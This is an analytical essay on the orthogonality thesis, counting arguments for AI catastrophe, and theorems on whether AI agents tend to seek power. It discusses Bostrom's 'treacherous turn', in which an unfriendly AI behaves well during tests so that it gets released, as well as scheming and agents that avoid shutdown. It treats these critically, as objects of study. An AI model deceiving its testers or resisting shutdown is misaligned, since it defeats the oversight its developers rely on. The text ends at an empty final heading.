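Belrose has called the orthogonality thesis trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on what it means. Belrose considers it trivial as a claim about what is logically possible and false as a claim about how probable different pairings of intelligence and goal are. Belrose also thinks the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that would make the thesis trivially true are bad. This objection concerns whether AI systems have goals in the relevant sense.

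*Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, Belrose's discussion with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush, appeared on 11 March 2024. Belrose was much prouder of it than of the essay on scheming. The three-way charge was already public by then, and only the charge of falsehood overlaps with the essay's argument. The claim that all goals are equally likely applies the principle of indifference to goals, so it faces the problem of how to divide them up. It would be implausible even without that problem, because developers try to produce some goals and avoid others.

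Defenders of the thesis mostly accept the first charge, though some prefer "obvious" to "trivial". They reply that the thesis was meant to be obvious and is useful because people have believed the opposite. Before he changed his mind, Yudkowsky himself argued in an early essay for building a superintelligence because it would serve almost any ultimate goal, whether joy, truth, God or freedom, better than we could. But by the same reasoning, someone whose ultimate goal was paperclips should build one too. Whether the machine does any good depends on its goal, which its intelligence does not determine.

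The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, challenges what he sees as a growing consensus in favour of the thesis. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as means to moral improvement. That is a reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are independent, but not a reason to doubt the weak form, because education could improve nearly everyone even though a brilliant scoundrel is possible. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version makes the same distinction, and considers the thesis obviously true of what people could build in principle but obviously false if it means that all combinations are equally easy to build.

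Even the weak form would be false on at least one philosophical view, which holds that nobody can understand what is right without being moved to do it. On this view, a mind that understood everything could not care only about paperclips. Its defenders can say that a paperclip maximiser does not truly understand morality. Arbital answers that this would not make the machine any less dangerous, since it might still predict exactly what people will say about right and wrong and be able to build structures that capture a star's energy. The weak form is therefore easiest to defend on Bostrom's narrow definition of "intelligence".

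Belrose is right that the weak form tells us very little about the future, since it is compatible with any probability that an AI will have bad goals, from nearly zero to nearly one. But it can still refute the claim that any superintelligence will be good, because a single possible exception makes that claim false. It might still be true that almost any superintelligence people are likely to build will be good, and arguing against that takes premises about what is probable. The thesis is also no more pessimistic than optimistic, since it implies that people could build a superintelligence with good goals.

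### Does wanting something add any difficulty?

Belrose also rejects the strong form, arguing that knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals. Modern AI systems get much of their ability from their training data, which suits some goals better than others. The billions of pages of human writing used to train a model contain countless examples of people helping one another, but hardly any of people devoted to counting the sand on Boracay. Belrose thinks Yudkowsky ignores this because he still pictures an AI as a clever mechanism built by hand, to which its builder can attach any goal.

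An AI can gain ability from practice as well as from data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a computer can generate as much practice as it needs. Most goals are not like that, and Belrose's premise seems right for most of them.

But the bribe example shows that it does not refute the strong form. If nobody has data on how to breed a rare orchid, a machine that wants orchids will be bad at producing them, but so will a machine that somebody pays to produce them. The missing data handicap both equally, and the strong form compares these two machines rather than a machine that wants orchids and one that wants to be helpful.

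Belrose's objection does show that developers will find some goals much harder to instil than others. Arbital treats this as a separate matter, and lists as a further claim that at least one feasible way of developing advanced AI would let people give it any goal they chose. Belrose could reply that an agent is of no practical interest if no realistic training process would produce it. That may be so, but the strong form could be irrelevant in practice and still be true.

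One test case in a 2026 dispute about the thesis was an agent that fills the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal is easy to describe, but the belief would interfere with pursuing it. If a prime number divides a product, it must divide at least one of the factors. Since 4 divides 2 × 2 but does not divide 2, an agent that reasoned freely from its belief would soon contradict itself. To avoid this, it would have to keep the belief out of its engineering calculations or refrain from drawing conclusions from it. Either would take extra machinery that an agent with only the paperclip goal doesn't need.

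Yudkowsky's version of the thesis excludes goals like this one, because they dictate how the agent must think as well as what it should bring about. The exclusion looks less arbitrary in the alien example. If the aliens paid only people who sincerely believed that 4 is prime, we would have trouble earning the money too. A goal can be short to describe but very hard to achieve, so the example does defeat a careless version of the strong form, in which an agent need be no more complicated than the description of its goal.

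The example also helps with the worry about minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A false belief about arithmetic can spoil any calculation that relies on it, including calculations about bridges and rockets. A desire for paperclips affects which bridges and rockets the agent builds, but it isn't a premise in those calculations, so an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants people to be happy can agree completely about whether a bridge will stand.

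Of the two objections to the strong form, Belrose's is about what developers can teach with the data they have, and the other is about whether a certain kind of mind could work. Neither depends on the principle of indifference, so both would be just as strong if we knew the correct probability of every goal.

### The 2026 dispute over "strong orthogonality"

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace started the dispute with the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The essay accepts what it calls logical orthogonality, that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. It disputes "empirical orthogonality", the idea that realistic training, self-modification and competition could plausibly end with a superintelligence devoted to some arbitrary, stupid goal. Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace expects the winners to pursue greater intelligence for its own sake, but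 does not predict that they will be kind to humans.

Part of the case against orthogonality is that competition selects for certain goals. Any agent in a competitive world needs intelligence and resources, so agents that value these things for themselves should tend to beat agents that value them only as a means to making paperclips. Critics replied that both forms of the orthogonality thesis concern what somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and they accepted that competition makes some goals more likely than others. This reply is correct as a defence of the thesis. The selection argument does contradict the claim that all goals are equally likely, but because it gives a reason to expect one kind of goal, the indifference objection does not apply to it either.

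But lumpenspace makes a second argument, which the critics' answer does not address. A goal is expressed in concepts, and concepts change as an agent learns. A machine that discovers new physics may have to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It will have to do this repeatedly, while resisting changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. If keeping such a goal takes more effort than keeping a different one, that counts against the strong form even if the agent has no competitors. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal, or in building successors that share it, would count against the thesis.

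Nobody has measured this burden, and the essay gives no estimate of it. Bostrom noted in 2012 that an agent whose picture of the world changes might translate its old goal into the new terms. A machine devoted to intelligence would also have to translate its goal. It would have to decide what counts as intelligence, a concept not much more precise than "paperclip".

The loss of efficiency that would refute the strong form depends on how strictly the thesis is stated. In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggests that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could think about 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have technology about as advanced. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency would approach 100 percent as systems became more sophisticated. Even if the thesis required only 50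 percent efficiency, he would call it "very likely" but considered 99 percent confidence far too high. He raised the possibility that systems whose only goal is to reproduce and expand their influence have a basic advantage. He also thought that, if orthogonality failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the strong form and the selection argument could both be right, because a paperclip maximiser could be almost as efficient as a rival and still lose. Suppose the two start with equal resources, but a small handicap slows the paperclip maximiser's growth, so that its resources double 95 times while the rival's double 100 times. The rival ends up with 2^5 = 32 times as much.

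## From possible goals to probable goals

Orthogonality concerns only which goals an AI could have, but a forecast of catastrophe also requires a claim about which goals it is likely to have. Bostrom adds that some bad goals are easier to build into an AI than good ones. Yudkowsky often adds that minds with good goals make up very little of the space of possible minds. Critics think Yudkowsky's claim contains the same mistake they found in the counting argument for scheming.

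### "No less possible" and "a lot easier"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again warns against assuming that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom. He writes that people may be able to build one that values human welfare, but that it is "no less possible", and "technically a lot easier", to build one that values only calculating pi. He concludes that without a special effort, the first superintelligence "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal".

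That conclusion doesn't follow from "no less possible". It is no less possible to open a restaurant on an oil rig than on a high street, but nobody would infer that the next restaurant may well be on an oil rig. The inference would look stronger if oil rigs were also much cheaper to rent and fit out.

Belrose thinks the most straightforward reading of Bostrom's two chapters is that he mistakes possibility for probability. Belrose argues that orthogonality is such a weak claim that Bostrom would otherwise have little need to bring it up. A commenter replied to Belrose online in 2024 that Bostrom makes two separate points: nobody should take good values for granted, and simple goals are technically easier to build, which would make them more likely. The commenter thought the claim about ease was wrong, but that would be a mistake about engineering rather than logic. The commenter also partly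 blamed Bostrom for the confusion, since he could have warned readers against the fallacy.

The commenter's reading fits the text better. Bostrom had already written in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, and he made the point before stating the orthogonality thesis. He explains why in the book, in a passage that Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) reprinted. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored, and very hard to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice.

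Bostrom's 2012 paper also lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. We might know what its designers intended and trust their competence. If they copied it from a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. Or we might work out which means would serve almost any goal. The first two methods would be useless if goals were random draws, so Bostrom does not seem to have pictured them that way.

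Belrose has a better case against the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?". Bostrom argues there that the first superintelligence may be able to shape the whole future, that it "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and that it would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. He adds that it might destroy us because we contain useful atoms and depend on many other resources. This makes doom the default only if "could easily" means that such goals are fairly likely, but the phrase might mean only that nothing prevents such goals.

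In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a 2015 review of the book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complains that Bostrom does not carefully separate a possible danger from a default one. He says the chapter's answer to its own title amounts to "maybe". He points out that thermodynamics also allows, "in principle", your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao.

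Even a careful summary can overstate the orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map of the book, describes the conclusion as a "plausible default outcome". It presents the orthogonality thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of final goals and do not determine them. If "independent" is meant statistically, it means P(g | i) = P(g), which Bostrom's own definition does not imply.

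### How the claim about ease has aged

Bostrom's comparison assumes that someone writes the goal as code. He was right about AI of that kind, since a few lines of code can count digits, while nobody could have written the code for flourishing. He also saw another route, and elsewhere suggested research on processes through which an AI would pick up suitable concepts as it developed.

Machine learning is now such a process. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system that learns from many examples tends to make small errors rather than leave out whole features. This is a reply to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is "fragile", because leaving out one part of it can ruin the whole. For example, an AI that had all our values except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are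 fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators almost never forget the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Machine learning is more likely to get values slightly wrong, and Grace doesn't know of a small error in values that would be catastrophic.

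Grace allows two exceptions. With a finite number of examples, the learned values will differ somewhat from the intended ones. Training might also create a schemer, a system that understands its situation, only pretends to have the intended values, and whose real goal could be almost anything.

A language model can tell a description of a thriving town from a description of a miserable one far better than any program somebody could have written by hand in 2014. This removes the measurement obstacle Bostrom described. That doesn't mean developers can make a model care about thriving towns, since recognising something is different from wanting it. But making it care about pi would no longer be any easier, because either goal would be a by-product of training.

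Part of the premise still holds for reinforcement learning, where developers need a score. A computer can score digits of pi, or a company's revenue, more easily and reliably than it can score human flourishing. Grace's outline of the standard case for AI risk includes an AI whose sole objective is to maximise revenue, which might profit a company for a time before doing obvious harm. This worry depends on what is easy to measure and what people will pay for, not on counting goals. It also points to particular goals, namely crude substitutes for what people want. But as the example of the gold coins showed, a model can score well without having the score as its goal, so the worry is not yet a forecast. Still, it gives some support to Bostrom's word "reductionistic", though none to "random".

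### Minds drawn from a vast space

Yudkowsky's case depends less on what is easy to build. In a 2008 essay, he argues from the number of possible minds, using a trillion bits instead of a million, but this argument supports only claims about what exists among those minds. He acknowledges this limit on Arbital, where he writes that orthogonality leaves open whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser.

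Other passages go further. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we find worthwhile with the galaxy. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.) In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares called it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, however it was trained.

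In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges collects these passages and argues that they rest on the same mistake as a well-known creationist argument. The creationist counts the ways to arrange the amino acids in a protein, notes that almost none of them work, and concludes that nature could never have found one that does. There are 20 common amino acids, so a chain of 150, for example, has 20^150, or about 10^195, possible sequences.

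But evolution changes proteins step by step instead of drawing whole ones at random. Mutations are random, and selection keeps the ones that help. If each correct amino acid helped a little by itself, 20 tries at each position would be enough, and the search would take at most 3,000 tries. That assumption is unrealistic, but working proteins do tend to resemble other working ones. Gyges gives the example of the proteins we use to see red and green, which are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could get one by modifying the other. Gyges argues that ignoring such steps makes a reachable protein seem impossible to reach.

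AI developers also work in steps, starting from existing systems and using data that people produced, so Gyges thinks the size of the space of minds is irrelevant. Goertzel had made a similar point. Yudkowsky's colleagues liked to say that a "random mind" would almost surely not care about humans, and Goertzel granted that this might be so but argued that a mind people engineer and teach is not random. Gyges also finds it odd that people who accept instrumental convergence, and so believe that capable minds have something in common, never look for regularities that would help us.

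This reading of Yudkowsky is partly unfair. In the 2013 sentence he makes a conditional claim, like "a randomly chosen key will not open this door", and doesn't claim that AI systems will have random utility functions. Gyges calls the passage "pretty conclusive", but using it to forecast AI systems' goals would require the further premise that training leaves an AI's goal as good as random from our point of view. Gyges also treats "vanishingly unlikely" as a technical term that only makes sense as a comparison of sizes, but it is ordinary English too. The claim that the training method makes no difference is stronger evidence for the reading, because defending it requires either a count of minds or an argument that covers every method.

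The comparison with proteins also has a limit. Rare working proteins turn up because natural selection favours proteins that work, and rare capable networks turn up because training favours high scores. Neither fact is evidence about a property that selection ignores. Selection explains why a wild mushroom can grow in a wood, but not whether we can safely eat it. The comparison is therefore a very good reply to someone who says machine learning can never produce a capable AI, but it answers someone who expects bad goals only if good goals help a network score well, and help more than bad goals would.

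Gyges argues that developers' data and objectives are full of human concerns, and that it would be much harder to make an intelligent system without them. This is a stronger reason to expect an AI to know a lot about what we value than to expect it to value the same things. Gyges also concedes that AI might turn out dangerous and that some values people hold would be bad for people. The essay succeeds in its argument against near-certainty, because the size of the space of possible goals can't justify 99 percent confidence.

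### Shifting the burden of proof

Some defenders say the count was only ever a starting point. In a 2021 debate in the comments under a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, one commenter used the example of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. We can be very confident that its map does not look like Earth's, because maps like Earth's are a tiny part of the space of possible maps. The commenter thought it barely matters that planets do not get their surfaces by random draws from that space, or that the one such planet we know well does look like Earth. By analogy, the commenter argued, anyone who says that AI will be fine by default should have to prove it.

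The other participant replied that nobody understands goals well enough to say that all but a very small region of them lead to disaster. An agent with unlimited, large-scale goals has reason to seek resources, but to conclude from this that most goals are disastrous, one has to assume that goals are unlimited and large-scale by default. Grace gives the example of someone whose main concern is to win a timed chess game. That goal is limited, and it gives them no reason to use up the clock gathering resources to become a better player. The defender did not think the reasoning was circular, but admitted there was a good chance they were wrong.

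The planet example is persuasive because the planet's coastlines formed independently of Earth's, so thousands of details would have to match by accident. If someone were building planets from photographs of Earth, we couldn't be confident of a mismatch just because matching maps are rare. We would want to know how good the builder was. AI developers are more like this builder, because they work from an enormous record of human life and mostly intend the result to be good for people.

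A burden of proof can also be justified without a counting argument. Regulators make drug companies show that a drug is safe because a mistake could kill people and the company is in the best position to run the tests. They don't need to estimate what share of all possible molecules is poisonous. Someone could demand the same of AI developers on the same grounds. That would settle who has to produce evidence, but it wouldn't show how probable a catastrophe is.

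### "Every reasonable measure"

If we weight possibilities equally, their probabilities depend on how we describe them, as Bertrand's chords showed. In May 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, defended counting arguments under a blog post that criticised them. The commenter accepted that the description matters in general, but argued that it makes no difference for human values. We could spread our uncertainty over many different spaces, the commenter wrote, and minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The blogger replied that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments".

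The retort is right that "almost none of them" needs a measure over measures, which raises the same puzzle one level up. But the defence doesn't need to weight the measures if every measure in some agreed class supports the same conclusion. For example, none of Bertrand's three methods gives a long chord a probability above 1/2, so someone who knew that one of the three was in use could safely refuse to bet on a long chord at even odds.

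The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "reasonable". A machine that draws only diameters produces a long chord every time. This seems an absurd way to choose a chord at random, but if that machine draws our chords, its method is the only one that matters. The commenter's rule was that friendly goals get a tiny share of any space unless somebody puts in "a bunch of very specific information". Training a network on trillions of words of human writing, and then on people's judgements of its answers, puts in such information, so the rule doesn't cover the kind of process that developers use.

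The commenter also offered a more concrete space, made up of every possible setting of a gigantic language model's weights. Some settings would yield a superintelligence, the commenter argued, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The blogger thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but responded with an analogy to evolution. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the blogger guessed that hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it wasn't hard for evolution to produce clever animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces AI systems that leave us alive.

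Legs became common because they help land animals find food and escape predators. Dolphins are cleverer than mice but have no legs, because legs are little use at sea. Like the mushroom example, this one shows that we have to ask what the process rewards. It supports neither optimism nor pessimism.

The commenter illustrated the view with explicitly made-up numbers. A superintelligence made from a random network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. If developers started from a pre-trained model, the chance might be about 20 percent, and further training might raise it to about 50 percent. The commenter concluded that counting provides some information, but that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. But it is hard to see what the first number contributes. If it had been one in 10^99, the commenter would presumably still have said 20 percent for a pre-trained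 model, because that figure comes from beliefs about pre-training.

The blogger and the commenter ended up closer than their opening remarks suggest. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the blogger thinks that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how people train AI. The blogger also refused to replace a confident forecast of doom with one of 50 percent, and said instead that we are deeply ignorant. The commenter thought this made no sense, because anyone would take a bet that wins a billion dollars if we survive AI and loses one cent if we don't, and so must have some probability in mind. The blogger accepted that such bets reveal a rough range, though not a precise number.

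### How many bits a friendly goal needs

The commenter's other argument was about information. If AIXI, the idealised planner, were given a random goal, with shorter descriptions more likely than longer ones, the commenter would bet 999,999 to 1 that it would not want to spend its time building anime cat-girls. Someone would have to write a lot of detail into the weighting to make that goal likely, and human values need a lot of detail too.

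If each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight, a friendly goal that takes 1,000 bits more to describe than "make paperclips" starts out 2^1000 (about 10^301) times less likely. Training data can make up this difference. An example that rules out half of the remaining rivals is worth one bit, so a thousand such examples would be enough, and training sets are vastly bigger than that. But an example helps only if the friendly goal and its rivals would give different answers to it.

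Specifying acceptable values may also take far fewer bits than it seems. Grace argues that because people's values differ, an AI's values only have to fall within some acceptable region, and nobody knows how large that region is. Suppose human values came down to 20 quantities. Fixing each to one part in a thousand would take about 200 bits, but if one part in four were good enough, 40 bits would do. A network that has learned to predict human writing also probably has some concept of human welfare already. If it has a million concepts, picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits, so "digits of pi" is no longer much simpler to specify than human welfare.

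The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, which undermines any appeal to simplicity that doesn't specify a language. Belrose and Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that an efficient language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, so "simple" in that language just means "likely". To find out whether friendly goals are simple for a neural network, we would have to know which goals training tends to produce, and that is what we wanted to learn from the count.

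Appealing to simplicity doesn't support the optimists either. Gyges mentions the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Mathematicians have proved that this stops being true if simpler problems get more weight. Gyges concludes from this that nobody has to search the whole space, because nearly all the weight is on a small, simple part of it. That helps explain why learning is possible. But in most programming languages, counting digits of pi is much simpler to specify than human flourishing, so weighting by simplicity favours it.

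### Three ways to weight a thousand goals

An invented catalogue of 1,000 goals illustrates the disagreement. Ten are friendly, meaning that people would do well if a powerful machine pursued them. Another 90 are unfriendly but short, like "calculate pi", and take 10 bits each to describe. The remaining 900 are also unfriendly and take 20 bits each, as do the friendly ones.

Suppose an AI could have any one of 1,000 goals, 10 of which are friendly. If the goals have equal weights, the probability of a friendly goal is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. Now suppose that 90 of the unfriendly goals are each 10 bits shorter to describe than the other 910 goals, and that each extra bit halves a goal's weight. Each short goal then has the weight of 2^10 = 1,024 long ones, and the probability of a friendly goal falls to 10/(90 × 1,024 + 910), or about 0.01 percent. Finally, suppose we weight the goals by how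 often people pursue them in 10,000 passages of human writing. If the goal is friendly in 7,000 of those passages, the probability is 70 percent.

Training then adds evidence. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a friendly goal after training = odds before × (chance that a friendly planner behaves this well in training / chance that an unfriendly one does)

The table gives the result if that last ratio is 1,000, and if it is 1.

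| Weighting | At the start | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| Simplicity | 0.01% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Human writing | 70% | 99.96% | 70% |

If training doesn't separate the goals, their relative probabilities depend entirely on the starting weights. The better training separates them, the less those weights matter, and with enough evidence they stop mattering.

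Of the three weightings, only the one based on human writing has an obvious connection with how people make AI systems, and the connection is loose. A model can learn to write a murderer's lines in a crime novel without wanting to murder anybody, or to write kindly without being kind. Counting passages is also still a form of counting. The example shows that anyone who says 1 percent or 0.01 percent has made a choice that needs a defence, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 70 percent.

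### Where the parallel with scheming is exact

Bostrom considers the objection that developers would test a superintelligence before letting it act in the world. His answer is the "treacherous turn", in which a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI behaves well during the tests because it sees that this is the best way to get released. If that is right, friendly and unfriendly machines do equally well in the tests, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the results barely change the starting weights. The classic argument then becomes the argument for scheming. Both compare the numbers of goals that would produce the same behaviour, and both need a measure over goals that nobody has, so Belrose and Pope's objection is equally strong against both.

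The hazy version of the argument for scheming also has a counterpart. Carlsmith says that scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it, and the 2021 commenter says that AI will probably be bad unless someone can explain why it would be fine. Both treat the lack of an explanation as a reason to judge likelihood by counting possibilities, and the count depends on how we divide them up.

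The parallel holds even without deception. The model that values round gold objects doesn't plan to deceive anyone, but it behaves the same in training as the one that values gold coins. The ratio is 1 for any two goals that agree on every training example, and a forecast that favours one of them because it belongs to a larger class is a counting argument.

The parallel with counting arguments fails when a forecaster has a reason to expect a particular goal. Bostrom gave one such reason when he claimed that simple goals are easier to program. Another is the worry that companies will train AI systems on revenue because it is easy to score. Bertrand's paradox about random chords doesn't refute these reasons, though facts about how people build AI systems could.

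## Counting reward functions in power-seeking theorems

Power helps with so many goals that we might expect an AI to seek it whatever its goal is. Researchers have been trying to prove versions of this idea since at least 2015. The best-known theorem, which appeared online in 2019 and at a conference in 2021, describes what is optimal for "most" reward functions, so it involves counting them. Alex Turner, who proved it with four colleagues, has since dismissed it as an irrelevant counting argument.

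### Three claims about power

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that tend to be conflated in the instrumental convergence thesis. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit, which a forecast of catastrophe requires, is the claim that those agents would be likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

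Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people would want to rule the world than would rob a bank.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, argues that the 2021 theorem and two later ones support goal pursuit only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that none of them establishes catastrophic goal pursuit.

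The theorems identify the actions that would be best for most of the goals in a certain set. That is more than goal realisation, because an action can be useful without being the best one available. But it is generous to read the theorems as showing even goal pursuit, because to conclude that agents are likely to take those actions, we also need to know which of those goals they are likely to have.

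### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes discounted reward.

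The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total to roughly an average reward per step, so it stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

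Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average, and one that can choose among three gets 3/4. By this measure, having more options means having more power, which matches the ordinary idea that people have more power when they have money and less when they are in prison.

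The average depends on which reward functions we include and how we weight them. If we were certain that an agent valued only shutdown, shutdown would have as much power as any state could. Turner and colleagues therefore compare options without weighting the whole space of reward functions. They take a reward function and reassign its numbers to the states in every possible order, which gives a finite set called an orbit. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it wins at least as often as it loses.

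Comparing reward functions within an orbit has a definite meaning that loose talk of "most possible goals" lacks, because there are infinitely many reward functions but each belongs to a finite orbit. However, this method counts every reordering in an orbit equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some reorderings than others.

### Eighteen orderings out of twenty-four

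Imagine a robot in a corridor with four doors. One leads to a switch that shuts it down permanently, and the others lead to a library, a workshop and a garden. Each door locks behind the robot, so it will stay forever wherever it goes. The robot values the four end states at 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and it is patient enough to ignore the walk down the corridor, so it will choose whichever state is worth 4.

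There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the values. Shutdown is worth 4 in six of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18.

Swapping values gives the same result and is closer to the general proof. In any of the six orderings that put shutdown first, swapping shutdown's value with the library's sends the robot to the library instead. Shutdown's value could also be swapped with the workshop's or the garden's, so each of the six orderings has three partners in which shutdown isn't first. These partners are all different, so there are 6 × 3 = 18 of them. The particular values don't matter as long as they all differ, so the ratio is the same in every such orbit.

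The theorem covers much more complicated environments. In Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost might die at once by going left but reach thousands of other situations by going right. Most reward functions therefore make going right optimal, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

But the theorem isn't specific to shutdown. In the corridor, 18 of the 24 orderings also make it optimal to avoid the garden, and 18 make it optimal to avoid the library. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the middle of a room, and most reward functions make it optimal not to stay there. Most orderings favor avoiding shutdown because it is only one of several places to end up. We care more about shutdown than about the garden because shutdown is how we would stop a misbehaving robot.

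The option that gives an agent the most power is also not always the one most likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent that goes north can reach three final states, while an agent that goes north-east can reach only two of them, but more directly. With random rewards, going north gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going north-east is optimal two times out of three, because going north is a detour unless the best state is the one that only north reaches.

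### When training favours shutdown

Now suppose that developers train the robot to accept being turned off, and that 90 percent of training runs produce a robot that values shutdown most. Since 18 of the 24 orderings still rank another door first, someone who predicted the robot's behaviour from the count would give it a 75 percent chance of avoiding shutdown, when the actual chance is 10 percent.

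The theorem holds for any probability distribution over reward functions, including this one, but it doesn't help a forecaster here. Suppose the 90 percent is spread evenly over the six orderings that put shutdown first, and the other 10 percent evenly over the remaining 18. The theorem compares this distribution with its three reorderings, which put the library, the workshop or the garden first 90 percent of the time. Under each of those, the robot avoids shutdown about 97 percent of the time. So "most" of the four distributions lead to shutdown avoidance, as the theorem requires, but the developers' training method corresponds to the original distribution, under which the robot shuts down 90 percent of the time.

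The count gives the right probability under one condition, permutation symmetry, which means that swapping the values an agent assigns to different outcomes doesn't change the probability of the assignment. If a robot is as likely to value the library at 4 and shutdown at 1 as the other way round, and likewise for every other swap, the probability that it avoids shutdown is 75 percent. Permutation symmetry is a weaker assumption than equal weights on all reward functions, because it doesn't require the values to follow any particular distribution. But it still means that nothing about how people made the robot favours one outcome over another, and training is supposed to make the robot favour some outcomes.

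Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking in the environments they describe. This applies the principle of indifference to reorderings. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard the designers' task is, and the theorem contains nothing about designers. Thorstad makes the same complaint and argues that such a result shows at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

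### From optimal agents to training methods

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that AI systems find the best possible policy, which real systems rarely do. It considers any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, rearranging the setting leads to the second. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, then in each orbit (a setting together with all its rearrangements), at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

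Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is a Pac-Man player who can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0, two put the ghost first and four put a fruit first. They call this a counting argument themselves. The player need not be good at maximising anything to be retargetable. A player who rolled a die and chose the ghost only on a 1 would also be retargetable, but one who always chose the ghost would not.

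Turner and Tadepalli then consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that was long very hard for AI. A learning method called DQN never leaves the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards can make it produce a player that does. Rearranging the rewards probably can redirect a better explorer, such as Go-Explore. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will usually be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore produce power-seeking agents "for most settings of the reward function".

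Unlike the corridor example, which counts goals that a robot might have, this conclusion counts rewards that developers might give. Developers choose rewards on purpose, so what holds for most possible rewards is weak evidence about the ones they will choose. The premise that rearranging the rewards changes what an agent does also implies that developers have some control over the agent's behaviour.

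In *Montezuma's Revenge*, too, two ways of counting give opposite answers. The player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every move except down leads to death. If the player ranks the moves themselves and makes the top one, four-fifths of the possible rankings put a move other than down first, and the player dies. If it ranks the situations it could eventually reach, most rankings favour going down, because nearly all of those situations require it to be alive.

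Both calculations are correct, just as Bertrand's three answers about the chord were. Which one to use depends on how the player makes decisions. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful in practice than retargetability over outcomes. This is a sensible judgement about what sort of AI people will want to build, and it can't be derived by counting orderings.

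### Turner's verdict

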